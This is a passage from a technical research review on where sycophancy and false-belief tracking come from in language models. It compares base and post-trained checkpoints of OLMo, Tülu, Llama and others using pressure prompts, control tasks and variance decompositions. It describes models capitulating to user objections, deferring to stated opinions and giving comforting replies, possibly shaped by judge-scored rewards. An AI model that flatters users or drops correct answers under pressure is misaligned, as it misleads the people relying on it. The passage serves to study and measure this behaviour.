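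The screen shouldn't be too strict, either. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to answer the questions about locations earlier and better than those about beliefs. The model could also tell who had moved the object, but it tended to name the same character when asked who had put the object in its first location. Requiring four correct answers would therefore discard many passages on which the model did track the locations.

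### False beliefs during the training of OLMo 2

Rivière and colleagues tracked performance on these tests during training in two model families. The Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens and stayed at chance at every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens. The 1B model didn't benefit from the additional text, but the 7B and 13B models improved towards the end of the main part of pretraining. Apparently neither size nor a large amount of text was enough by itself.

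A model can score at chance overall and still follow a consistent strategy. Averaged over its pretraining checkpoints, Pythia 12B answered 34% of false-belief passages and 64% of true-belief passages correctly, as one would expect from a model that tends to choose the object's real location.

Post-training helped the 13B model most with implicit false-belief passages, in which David merely goes to get the wine, and barely changed its accuracy on explicit ones. Success on the implicit passages is the hardest to explain without some tracking of what David knows, since the last sentence doesn't mention his mind. In concurrent work on the same passages, Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that post-training helped OLMo 2 with false beliefs, especially SFT and DPO in the smaller models.

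Their figures for the end of pretraining make it possible to see what the word "thinks" does. The table converts their accuracies into how often the model chose the old location, which is correct only if the character was away:

| OLMo 2 model | Last sentence | Character was away | Character watched | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
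| 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

The word "thinks" pushes the 13B model towards the old location almost regardless of what the character saw. The model chooses that location 94% of the time when the character has a false belief, which is correct, but also 81% of the time when the character watched the move. Testing only explicit false beliefs would hide this error. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model favoured the old location when asked where Marta thinks the object is, even though she had moved it herself.

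Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from how people use the word. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* it, and "Alex thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. If so, the distortion would also come from pretraining. It survived post-training in the 13B model.

The implicit passages are better evidence of where the ability came from. Before any post-training, the 13B model already chose the old location 44 points more often when the character had been away, so post-training did not create the ability to distinguish the two cases. The later gain was not just a stronger preference for the old location, because that would have lowered accuracy on true beliefs, where Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw little effect of post-training at this size. In terms of the five verdicts, SFT and DPO either amplified the ability or made it visible,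 but this comparison isn't enough to determine which.

In the 32B model, by contrast, post-training markedly lowered true-belief accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and found that ordinary instruction tuning partly corrected the weakness on implicit false beliefs, while training for reasoning made it worse, effects that a single average for post-training would have hidden.

### The early dispute about sycophancy

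The stories about David test how a model represents a character. Sycophancy involves modelling the user, and researchers have disagreed about its origin since 2022. That year, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies in which a user stated an opinion, then asked a question about that opinion. Large models mostly gave the answer the user would like, even without RLHF. Model size seemed to matter much more than RLHF.

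A rerun on OpenAI's models gave different results. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 showed a lot. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a polite, helpful assistant, and so wasn't strictly a base model. The OpenAI results didn't clearly show that reinforcement learning caused sycophancy either, because text-davinci-002 hadn't been trained with it.

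In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. They also found that sycophantic feedback and answers became more common in one 52-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later re-examined three preference datasets and narrowed the claim. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on preference data can therefore reward agreement without teaching a model to flatter users in general.

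### Sycophancy at every stage of three lineages

Yang and colleagues tested the preference explanation directly by running three benchmarks on the checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. SycEval asks 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions and then tries to talk the model out of its correct answers, using simple disagreement, claims of expertise, invented arguments and invented citations. The score is the share of these attempts that succeed. The Perez questions measure agreement with a user's opinion, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether replies to personal questions comfort the user, avoid clear guidance or accept the user's framing. AI judges scored all three (in percent):

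| Benchmark | Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO or APO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
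| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the model does after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy and that pretraining and SFT matter more. The evidence is good for the DPO and APO stages of these three lineages. It doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause, because much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already been through preference training, as the researchers acknowledge.

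A ratio of scores is also a poor measure of what a stage contributed, because the SFT checkpoint's score includes whatever the base model already did. On agreement with opinions, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint has 85% of the final score, but the base model already has 77%. Post-training added 21.9 points, of which SFT accounts for 8.0, DPO for 2.2 and the final RLVR stage for 11.7, so more than half of the rise came from reinforcement learning after preference optimisation had ended.

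The jump was largest for political questions, where agreement rose from 75.2% to 93.0%. The same stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3, so the jump is not a general effect of RLVR. How it bears on the two accounts depends on what the stage rewarded, which the stage's name alone does not show. If the reward came only from automatic checks of tasks such as mathematics, agreement was a side effect. If an AI judge also scored some replies, the model may have learned to give replies that the judge scores highly.

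The gap for SmolLM3 is different because the table leaves out its mid-training checkpoint. Agreement with opinions appears to rise by 20 points from base to SFT, but it had already reached 96.1% at mid-training, and SFT lowered it. On SycEval, the score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% at mid-training, then rose to 53.4% at SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would give the wrong direction for SFT's effect on both benchmarks.

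The measured effect of post-training also depends on the readout. In a separate part of their study, Yang and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers A and B on 300 of the opinion questions, using worked examples for the base models and chat templates for the final ones. Of the probability OLMo 3 gave to the two letters, an average of 80% went to the agreeable answer both before and after post-training, so the 21.9-point rise found in judged free text disappeared. In the other two lineages, the rise shrank by about half. Neither readout is simply the right one. The final OLMo 3 model gave the two letters only a third of its total probability, so it would usually have written something else first. A claim that post-training increased agreement should therefore specify that the increase was in judged free text.

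### What SycEval measured in the base models

The base models' high SycEval scores seem inconsistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that capitulation is largely absent before post-training. This may be partly because SycEval presents half of its rebuttals before the model has answered. Those rebuttals test deference, which base models do show. The prompt may also have contributed. After an objection, the base models had to continue from the words "Revised Answer:", which suggest that the answer should change, whereas the post-trained models received the objection as a new message.

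The pooled score also depends on the mix of questions, which differs between checkpoints because each is tested only on questions it first answered correctly. In the Tülu 3 lineage, SFT lowered the rate from 54.6% to 27.6% in mathematics but raised it from 61.2% to 79.6% in medicine, and the pooled rate fell from 59.0% to 50.9%. Mathematics must therefore have supplied about a third of the base model's scored attempts but more than half of the SFT model's. With the base model's mix of questions, the SFT model's pooled rate would have been about 62%, slightly above the base model's. Comparing the checkpoints only on questions that both answered correctly would avoid this problem, though a difference could still reflect how firmly each model held its answer.

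### Malformed replies from base models

Base models often write replies that a judge can't sensibly score. In one ELEPHANT test, the models had to say only whether the author of a post was at fault, and an online community had blamed the author in all 2,000 posts. SmolLM3's base model sided with the author in 0.2% of cases and OLMo 3's in 99.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that each of these models gave nearly every post the same label. Neither was judging the posts, so the scores don't show that SFT made SmolLM3 far more sycophantic (up to 81.7%) and OLMo 3 less sycophantic (down to 88.4%).

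Longer replies are harder to deal with. The researchers used another AI judge to remove base-model replies that were incoherent or didn't address the user, which left only 15% to 48% of them. The ELEPHANT scores for base models in the table above use these remaining replies. Averaging the same four measures over all replies gives much lower scores:

| Lineage | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | SFT | Rise with all replies | Rise with coherent replies |
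|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 30.0 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 36.9 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 37.6 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 36.9 | 27.0 |

Counting every reply makes the base model look less sycophantic than it is, because incoherent replies, such as a page of repeated words, aren't supportive. Counting only the coherent replies may overstate its sycophancy. A base model is probably coherent most often when it imitates an advice columnist or a chatbot, and those are the sources most likely to sound supportive.

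Counting all replies or only coherent ones also affects the comparison with people. Human replies comforted the user in 19% of the advice questions. The three base models did so in 22% to 30% of all their replies, which is fairly close, but in 37% to 47% of their coherent ones. The figures for all replies fit a model that imitates ordinary human advice, while those for coherent replies suggest that something else in the training data had already made these models more comforting than the people in the sample.

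For posts whose authors the community had blamed, only 15% of the OLMo 3 base model's replies passed the filter, and 19.6% of those comforted the author, which is about 3% of all its replies to these posts. The true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the discarded replies would have been comforting in a readable form, to 88%, if all of them would have been. The SFT checkpoint's 74% is within that range, so these data alone can't rule out that the base model was already just as comforting.

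Better prompting can narrow the range more than better filtering can. Researchers could give the base model a few worked examples with a neutral tone, or sample several replies to each post until most posts have at least one readable reply. They can then compare the two checkpoints on the same posts and report the share of unreadable replies next to the score.

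## Separating new modelling from obedience and firmer answers

Post-training can make a model better at following instructions, surer of its answers and often more likely to give way when a user objects. Any of these changes can look like new human modelling. A model may agree with users more because it has learned to work out what they want to hear, or because it now acts on whatever a message contains. These changes can also hide human modelling. For example, a model may give a user's opinion more weight than before but be too sure of its answer to change it. The rates that Yang and colleagues report for each stage can't separate these cases, because they measure how often the model changed its answers but not how firmly it held them.

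### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues measured both in 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters), using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question on its own and then with one added sentence naming an option, such as "I think the answer is B". The added sentences varied in who was speaking, how reliable that person was and how strongly they stated their answer. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the option letters.

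Write $\hat a$ for the answer the model prefers on its own and $x$ for the option that the sentence names. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities without the sentence and $p$ the probabilities with it. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer, in natural log-odds, and the push is the part of that lead that the sentence removes:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

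A flip means that $x$ becomes the model's top answer. Then $p(x)$ is at least as large as $p(\hat a)$, so $\text{gap}_s \le 0$, and therefore $\text{push} \ge \text{gap}_0$. (The reverse can fail when there are more than two options, because a third option may come out on top.)

Here is an illustration with two options and made-up numbers:

| | Lead before | Push | Lead after | Probability of own answer | Flip? |
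|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | Yes |
| Tuned model | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 99% → 88% | No |

In log-odds, the sentence moved the tuned model twice as far as the base model. The tuned model looks more resistant if we count flips or compare changes in probability, which were 11 points for the tuned model and 35 for the base model.

Log-odds are also an imperfect measure, because the push can grow when influence has not. Suppose post-training only made the base model sharper, multiplying all its log-odds by three. Its lead would grow from 1.0 to 3.0 and its push from 1.5 to 4.5, but it would flip on exactly the same questions as before. A larger push is therefore good evidence of more influence only if the model's log-odds have not grown in general.

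### The same suggestions before and after post-training

Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three datasets and by up to 17 points on the fourth, TruthfulQA. Scale did not have this effect. In plain text, the median lead was 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 5.0 for the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model.

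Yao and colleagues compared equally firm answers by sorting the questions each checkpoint got right into five groups by lead. Within a checkpoint, the push from "I think the answer is X" differed between groups by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead grew several-fold, so flips became much rarer as the lead grew. A checkpoint's overall flip rate therefore mostly reflects its leads. The post-trained models flipped less than their base models, even though the push on them was no weaker.

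The researchers also ranked the sentences by how strongly they influenced the models. They picked ten comparisons, such as a professor versus a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or a user who insists versus one who hedges. In 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons in five lineages on four datasets), the same sentence had the stronger influence on both the base model and its released descendant. The cases are not all independent, since Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 share a base model, and sentences in the middle of the ranking changed places. Still, the result is good evidence that base models already distinguish between sources, because sharpening alone can't create or reverse a ranking.

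Much of what looks like deference in a base model is a reaction to seeing an option's letter in the prompt. Some control prompts said only "One of the listed options is B", without claiming that B was correct. This mention produced between half and all of the shift toward B that a professor's statement did. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion shifted the answer only about one logit further than the mention did (a logit is one unit of log-odds, and multiplies the odds by about 2.7).

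One difference does look like a new use of information about a person. A claim by the stranger who is nearly always wrong influenced base models of every size about as much as a bare mention did. In the chat format, it influenced the post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters by 3.6 to 4.3 logits less than a bare mention did. General obedience wouldn't explain this, because an obedient model would follow the stranger too, but sharpening could have enlarged a slight discount that the base models already applied.

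### Giving way to an objection

In another test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." On MMLU's general-knowledge questions, the base models of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in every firmness group. Qwen2.5's base model did the same except in its two least firm groups. All three gave up almost none of their firmest answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Greater firmness can't explain this increase, since it should have made the models keep more answers.

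The OLMo 2 base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection, and counting its replies as either kept or abandoned answers would have assumed the result. Capitulation grows across OLMo 2's later checkpoints, from SFT to DPO to the released model, but without a usable base result we can't tell whether SFT introduced it. The evidence that capitulation is largely absent before post-training therefore comes from three base models, which may have kept their answers simply by repeating the letter already in the text. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, planted the first answer, subtracted the effect of a neutral reply and found capitulation before post-training in most lineages. The next section returns to this conflict.

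The wording of the objection also matters. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it flipped only 12% to 52%. Even the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time, however firm its answer. Base models therefore resist mainly objections that name no alternative.

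Most of the post-trained models gave up firm answers almost as readily as loose ones when given a named alternative. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. A model could do this by following a simple rule, such as "change the answer when the user disagrees", without inferring anything about the user. Varying who objects would help test this. If the model gives way equally to a specialist and to someone who is nearly always wrong, there is little reason to think it is modelling either of them.

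The chat template is another possible cause of these differences, so Yao and colleagues ran base models in the chat templates of their post-trained descendants, and post-trained models in plain text. For most base models the template changed the median lead by less than half a logit, and it never changed a sentence's push by more than 1.3. The post-trained Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models were about as firm in plain text as in chat, so their extra firmness comes from their weights. Mistral's lead was 5–8 logits in plain text and 14–16 in chat. The objection tests used the chat template for every checkpoint, so this control covers deference but not capitulation.

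### Firmness in 56 models

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar separation in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one true option and one plausible but false option. Eight kinds of pressure endorsed the false option, for example by citing an expert or offering a bribe. Five controls added a social setting without endorsing either option, such as a user saying only that they are a professor. Each control flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so mentioning a person had almost no effect here unless that person favoured an option.

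To isolate instruction tuning, De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their post-trained versions on questions where both preferred the truth before any pressure. The median lead grew by 10.75 logits, and flips fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The median push also grew, by 2.67 logits, but the tuned models' leads were 3.9 times as spread out, which is the sharpening problem again. To correct for this, they divided each model's push by the spread of its own leads. The difference in push shrank to 0.15 standard deviations in the tuned models' favour, too small to distinguish from zero, while the gain in lead remained large at 1.10. On this evidence, instruction tuning makes a model's answers firmer but does not detectably reduce how far pressure moves them.

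That average hides a difference between small and large models. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The paired comparison also used only 87 distinct questions. The tuned models answered in their chat format, so some of the 10.75 logits may come from the template, as they would for Mistral in Yao and colleagues' test.

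The bribery results show why a study should report flips as well as typical leads. Tuning raised the lead as much for these prompts as for any others, because the lead is measured before the pressure is applied. But tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones, so the flip rate barely changed. Flips depend on the questions where the model is nearly undecided, unlike the median question.

### Cues with nobody behind them

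Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave five base models and their post-trained versions identical prompts with misleading cues. Four of the base models flipped their answers 0.2% to 4% as many times as their post-trained versions, while Qwen2.5's base model flipped more often than its post-trained version. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

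Small leads make flips easier, so they can't explain why base models flipped so rarely. Part of the gap could arise because the totals don't adjust for how many questions each model answered correctly without the cue, and only those answers can flip. But OLMo 2's flip rates do adjust for this, and they still rise steeply.

Gupta and colleagues considered the objection that post-training had only made the models more sensitive to instructions. They replied that only one of their seven cues, the user's suggested answer, resembles an instruction. Another consists of worked examples in which questions ending in the word "squares" always have the same answer letter. The reply is fair, but it also weakens any explanation in terms of human modelling, because the "squares" pattern doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. If post-training makes a model follow both that pattern and the user's suggestion,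 it may have changed how the model uses everything in its context. The researchers leave this possibility open.

### A control task without a mind

This suggests pairing each test of human modelling with a control task that has the same format and difficulty but no mind to model. For false beliefs, the traditional control is the "false photograph". *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* (Arora, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) gives a matching pair. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van drive towards the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the question is where she will look for it. In the photograph story, Julia takes a picture of the van by a pond, the van moves to the market place, and the question is where the van is in the picture. In both stories, the right answer differs from the van's actual location.

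In people, success on the photograph task does not guarantee success on the false-belief task. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, typically developing children find the two tasks about equally hard. Autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, reliably pass the photograph task while struggling with false beliefs.

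The match is imperfect, however. Arora and colleagues point out that the photograph correctly shows where the van was, while Julia is wrong about where the van is now. They describe a closer match, in which the vendor's sign still points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall. The two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. Adults in *Multisession Anodal tDCS on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Improves Mentalizing Processes* answered the photograph questions faster and more accurately than the belief questions. The same questions may not be harder for a language model, so researchers should check the match on the base model they are studying.

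Different behaviours need different controls:

| Behaviour | Control | What the control keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a false belief | Outdated photograph | An object that moves and a record of its old place | A mind, and any error about the present |
| Tracking a false belief | Misleading sign | The same, plus an error about the present | A mind |
| Following a user's suggestion | Bare mention of an option | The letter in the prompt | Anyone who favours it |
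| Giving way to an objection | "Please give your final answer" | A second message from the user | Disagreement |

### Difference-in-differences

With scores on both tasks before and after post-training, one can subtract the control's improvement from the improvement on the belief task. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be accuracy on the belief task before and after, $c_0$ and $c_1$ accuracy on the control, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

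$$D = \big[\operatorname{logit}(b_1) - \operatorname{logit}(b_0)\big] - \big[\operatorname{logit}(c_1) - \operatorname{logit}(c_0)\big]$$

Suppose that accuracy rises from 55% to 80% on false beliefs and from 60% to 82% on photographs. Then

$$D = (1.386 - 0.201) - (1.516 - 0.405) \approx 1.186 - 1.111 = 0.075$$

If the belief task had improved exactly as much as the control in log-odds, its accuracy would have reached 78.8%, so only 1.2 points of its 25-point gain are specific to beliefs. Even those 1.2 points could easily be noise, because with 200 independent answers behind each of the four percentages, the 95% confidence interval for $D$ is about ±0.64. Distinguishing a $D$ of 0.075 from zero would take nearly 15,000 answers for each percentage, though testing the same questions at both checkpoints could reduce that number.

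The subtraction assumes that, without any new human modelling, both tasks would have improved equally. Whether this holds can depend on the scale. Suppose scores rise from 50% to 70% on beliefs and from 80% to 95% on photographs. Beliefs gained 5 points more than photographs, but 0.71 less in log-odds. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes how such interactions can appear on one scale and vanish on another. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) finds that the conditions for the assumption to hold on every scale are often restrictive without random assignment of the treatment.

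Matching the two tasks' starting scores makes their gains easier to compare. If both start at 60%, the one that ends higher has improved more on any sensible scale. Researchers should use one set of runs to pick the matching questions and another to measure the starting scores. Otherwise they will select questions that the base model got right by luck, and its score on those will tend to fall when they test it again.

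The same subtraction works for Yao and colleagues' pushes, with the bare mention as the control. In the base models, the user's opinion pushed the answer about one logit further than the mention did. In the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, it pushed the answer two to four logits further, so $D$ is roughly one to three. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, $D$ is close to zero. But threefold sharpening would turn a difference of one logit into three without any change in how the model treats people, so the positive values don't establish new human modelling.

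### What a photograph control can isolate

How much a photograph control removes depends on how the model solves the belief and photograph tasks. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied this in two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-14B and, for some tests, Gemma-2-27B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. A parallel story has a photograph in place of Alice. A third task uses Python code, where `b = a.copy()` preserves the old contents of a list when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not.

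The researchers looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that affected the answer. They took one head's output from one prompt, substituted it into a matched prompt and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. In Qwen, one group of heads responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable had diverged from the current state of the world. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. For divergence, the pattern of effects across heads was similar in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

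They then steered 22 of the divergence heads by adding a direction to each head's output, the average difference between diverged and non-diverged prompts. On belief questions, the direction from photograph prompts moved the answer by 23.2 logits more than a random direction did, compared with 20.9 for the direction from belief prompts and 15.6 for the one from code prompts. Transfer to photograph questions was weaker. There, the belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect, and the code direction had 23%.

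If post-training strengthened only these shared heads, scores on both beliefs and photographs would rise and $D$ would be close to zero. The model would still have become better at working out where Alice will look and using that in its answer, which this report defines as human modelling. A $D$ of zero rules out only a gain specific to minds, so a study should also report the raw improvement.

A positive $D$ can have more than one cause. The photograph story states whether the picture was taken before or after the move, while the belief story requires the model to infer what Alice knows from what she could see. $D$ would rise if the model got better at this inference, which is the change we hope to detect. It could also rise if the model's response to a word like "thinks" changed. That word pushed OLMo 2's answers towards the old location even when the character had watched the move. Including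 stories in which Alice sees the truck leave, and photographs taken after the move, would help to reveal the effect of the wording.

Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits that handle only beliefs. Their stories are also simple and regular enough that the models could be using an abstract template. Since they tested no base models, their results don't show whether the shared heads came from pretraining or post-training.

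## Crossing base models with post-training routes

Comparing checkpoints from one lineage can show what a training stage did to one model, but not what it would have done to another. Huang and Cai measured how much two sizes of Tülu 3 capitulated on factual claims. Their score is the share of answers a model dropped when the user disagreed, minus the share it dropped after a neutral remark. Tülu 3's post-training raised this score from 6 to 12 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, but lowered it from 20 to 13 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Someone who had studied only the smaller model's lineage would have concluded that this kind of post-training makes models capitulate more.

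### Two designs and the grid they form

A post-training route is the series of stages between a base model and a released one. One design applies several routes to the same base, so pretraining can't explain the differences between the resulting sibling models. The other design, cross-tuning, applies the same post-training data to different bases, so the data alone can't explain the differences between the resulting models.

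Combining the designs gives a grid. Researchers can build one from Llama 3.1 without training anything, because three organisations have post-trained both of these sizes. The grid below uses Huang and Cai's capitulation scores on factual claims, in percentage points:

| Size | Base model | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 6 | 12 | 22 | 25 |
| 70B | 20 | 13 | 9 | 16 |

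All three routes raised capitulation in the small model and lowered it in the large one. To see how much of the variation among the six post-trained models goes with the base and how much with the route, write the score of each training run as

$$y_{brs} = \mu + \beta_b + \rho_r + \gamma_{br} + \varepsilon_{brs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\beta_b$ is the average effect of base $b$, and $\rho_r$ is the average effect of route $r$. The interaction $\gamma_{br}$ is the additional effect specific to combining base $b$ with route $r$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{brs}$, is the effect of the seed $s$, a number that fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples.

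For the six post-trained models, $\mu$ is 16.2. The 8B models average 19.7 and the 70B models 12.7, so the base terms are +3.5 and −3.5. The route terms are −3.7 for Tülu 3, −0.7 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and +4.3 for Hermes 3. The base accounts for 39% of the variation and the route for 34%, based on the sums of these squared terms. The remaining 27% could be interaction or seed variation, which cannot be separated with only one model per combination.

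These scores come from prompts with role tags. With chat templates, the base's share rises to 54% and the route's falls to 19%. The shares therefore describe only these six models, measured in one way, and Lewontin's warning about dividing up causes also applies. The bases also differ in size, and each organisation may have adjusted its recipe between sizes.

### How many runs each term needs

For a grid of $m$ bases and $k$ routes with $n$ seeds per combination, the requirements are:

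| Term | Smallest comparison | Independent comparisons in the grid | With 2 bases, 2 routes and 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One route on two bases (2 runs) | $m-1$ | 1 |
| Route | Two routes from one base (2 runs) | $k-1$ | 1 |
| Interaction | Two routes from each of two bases (4 runs) | $(m-1)(k-1)$ | 1 |
| Seed | One combination trained twice (2 runs) | $mk(n-1)$ | 8 |

Five runs are enough to estimate all four terms if one combination is run twice and the variation between seeds is assumed to be the same for every combination. But a single repeat estimates that variation only very roughly. Even with three runs of one combination, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds goes from about half the estimate to six times it, assuming normally distributed scores. With three runs of each of the four combinations, it goes from 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate.

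More seeds don't make up for having few base models. Two base models give only one comparison, however often one retrains them. That comparison can show that these two differ, but it provides very little evidence about how much base models differ in general.

### Cross-tuning in practice

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) carried out the 12-run version in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases in the models' own choices, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They did not study human modelling, but the design would work equally well for it.

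The researchers chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose released instruction-tuned versions had some biases in opposite directions. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the tuned T5 scored 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. If the instruction data determined the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have had the most similar biases.

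Models with the same base had more similar profiles than models with the same data. On a measure of how cleanly a grouping separates the 32-score profiles, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A second measure, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, can be converted into shares of the total variation. The base accounts for about a fifth, the data for about an eighth, and a random grouping for just under a tenth. The base therefore mattered more than the data, but most of the variation was due to neither on its own. The paper's conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes these biases is right about which of the two factors matters more, but it overstates how much of the total variation the base explains.

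Itzhak and colleagues saved compute by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and may preserve more of the base model than full training does. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which eases this concern. However, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the text. The experiment swapped only SFT data, and a version for human modelling would also need to swap the preference data or the reward. It could score how much the user influences an answer, beyond the influence of a bare mention.

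### Planted answers at 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai compared routes on a much larger scale, testing 741 checkpoints of released models from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. In one of their 240 short moral accounts, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answers.

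The user then states an opinion, objects without naming a verdict, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The model gives a second verdict, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the two words. Capitulation to a stated opinion is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big[\text{flip}(v, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(v, \text{neutral})\big]$$

where $v$ is the planted verdict and "flip" is the probability that the second verdict differs from it.

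Subtracting the flips that follow a neutral remark greatly lowers the capitulation scores of early checkpoints. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped 46% of planted verdicts after the neutral remark and 70% after an opposing opinion. Its capitulation score was therefore 0.24, about a third of the 0.70 it would have been if every flip after an opposing opinion had counted.

Mid-training then added data that included instructions, and within 2,000 steps capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59. Flips after an opposing opinion rose to 91%, while flips after the neutral remark fell to about 32%. So 21 of the 35 points came from yielding more often to opposition, and the other 14 from keeping the verdict more often when nobody opposed it. Deference to an opinion that the user stated before any answer stayed at 0.33 to 0.34. Perhaps the model was learning how conversations usually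 go, with an assistant standing by its answer until someone disagrees.

The timing of the jump in OLMo 3 doesn't prove that the instructions caused it, since mid-training also changed other parts of the data. Pretraining for Apertus v1 8B also included instruction-style text, but capitulation stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. A third model, K2-Horizon 3.7B, already capitulated at its first public checkpoint. The evidence for the jump in OLMo 3 also comes only from prompts with role tags, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the chat template.

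In most lineages, the base model already showed capitulation and deference. Across 29 lineages, the median size of the change in capitulation from base to released model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others. Under the five verdicts, post-training more often amplified or suppressed capitulation than created it.

### Which questions a model yields on

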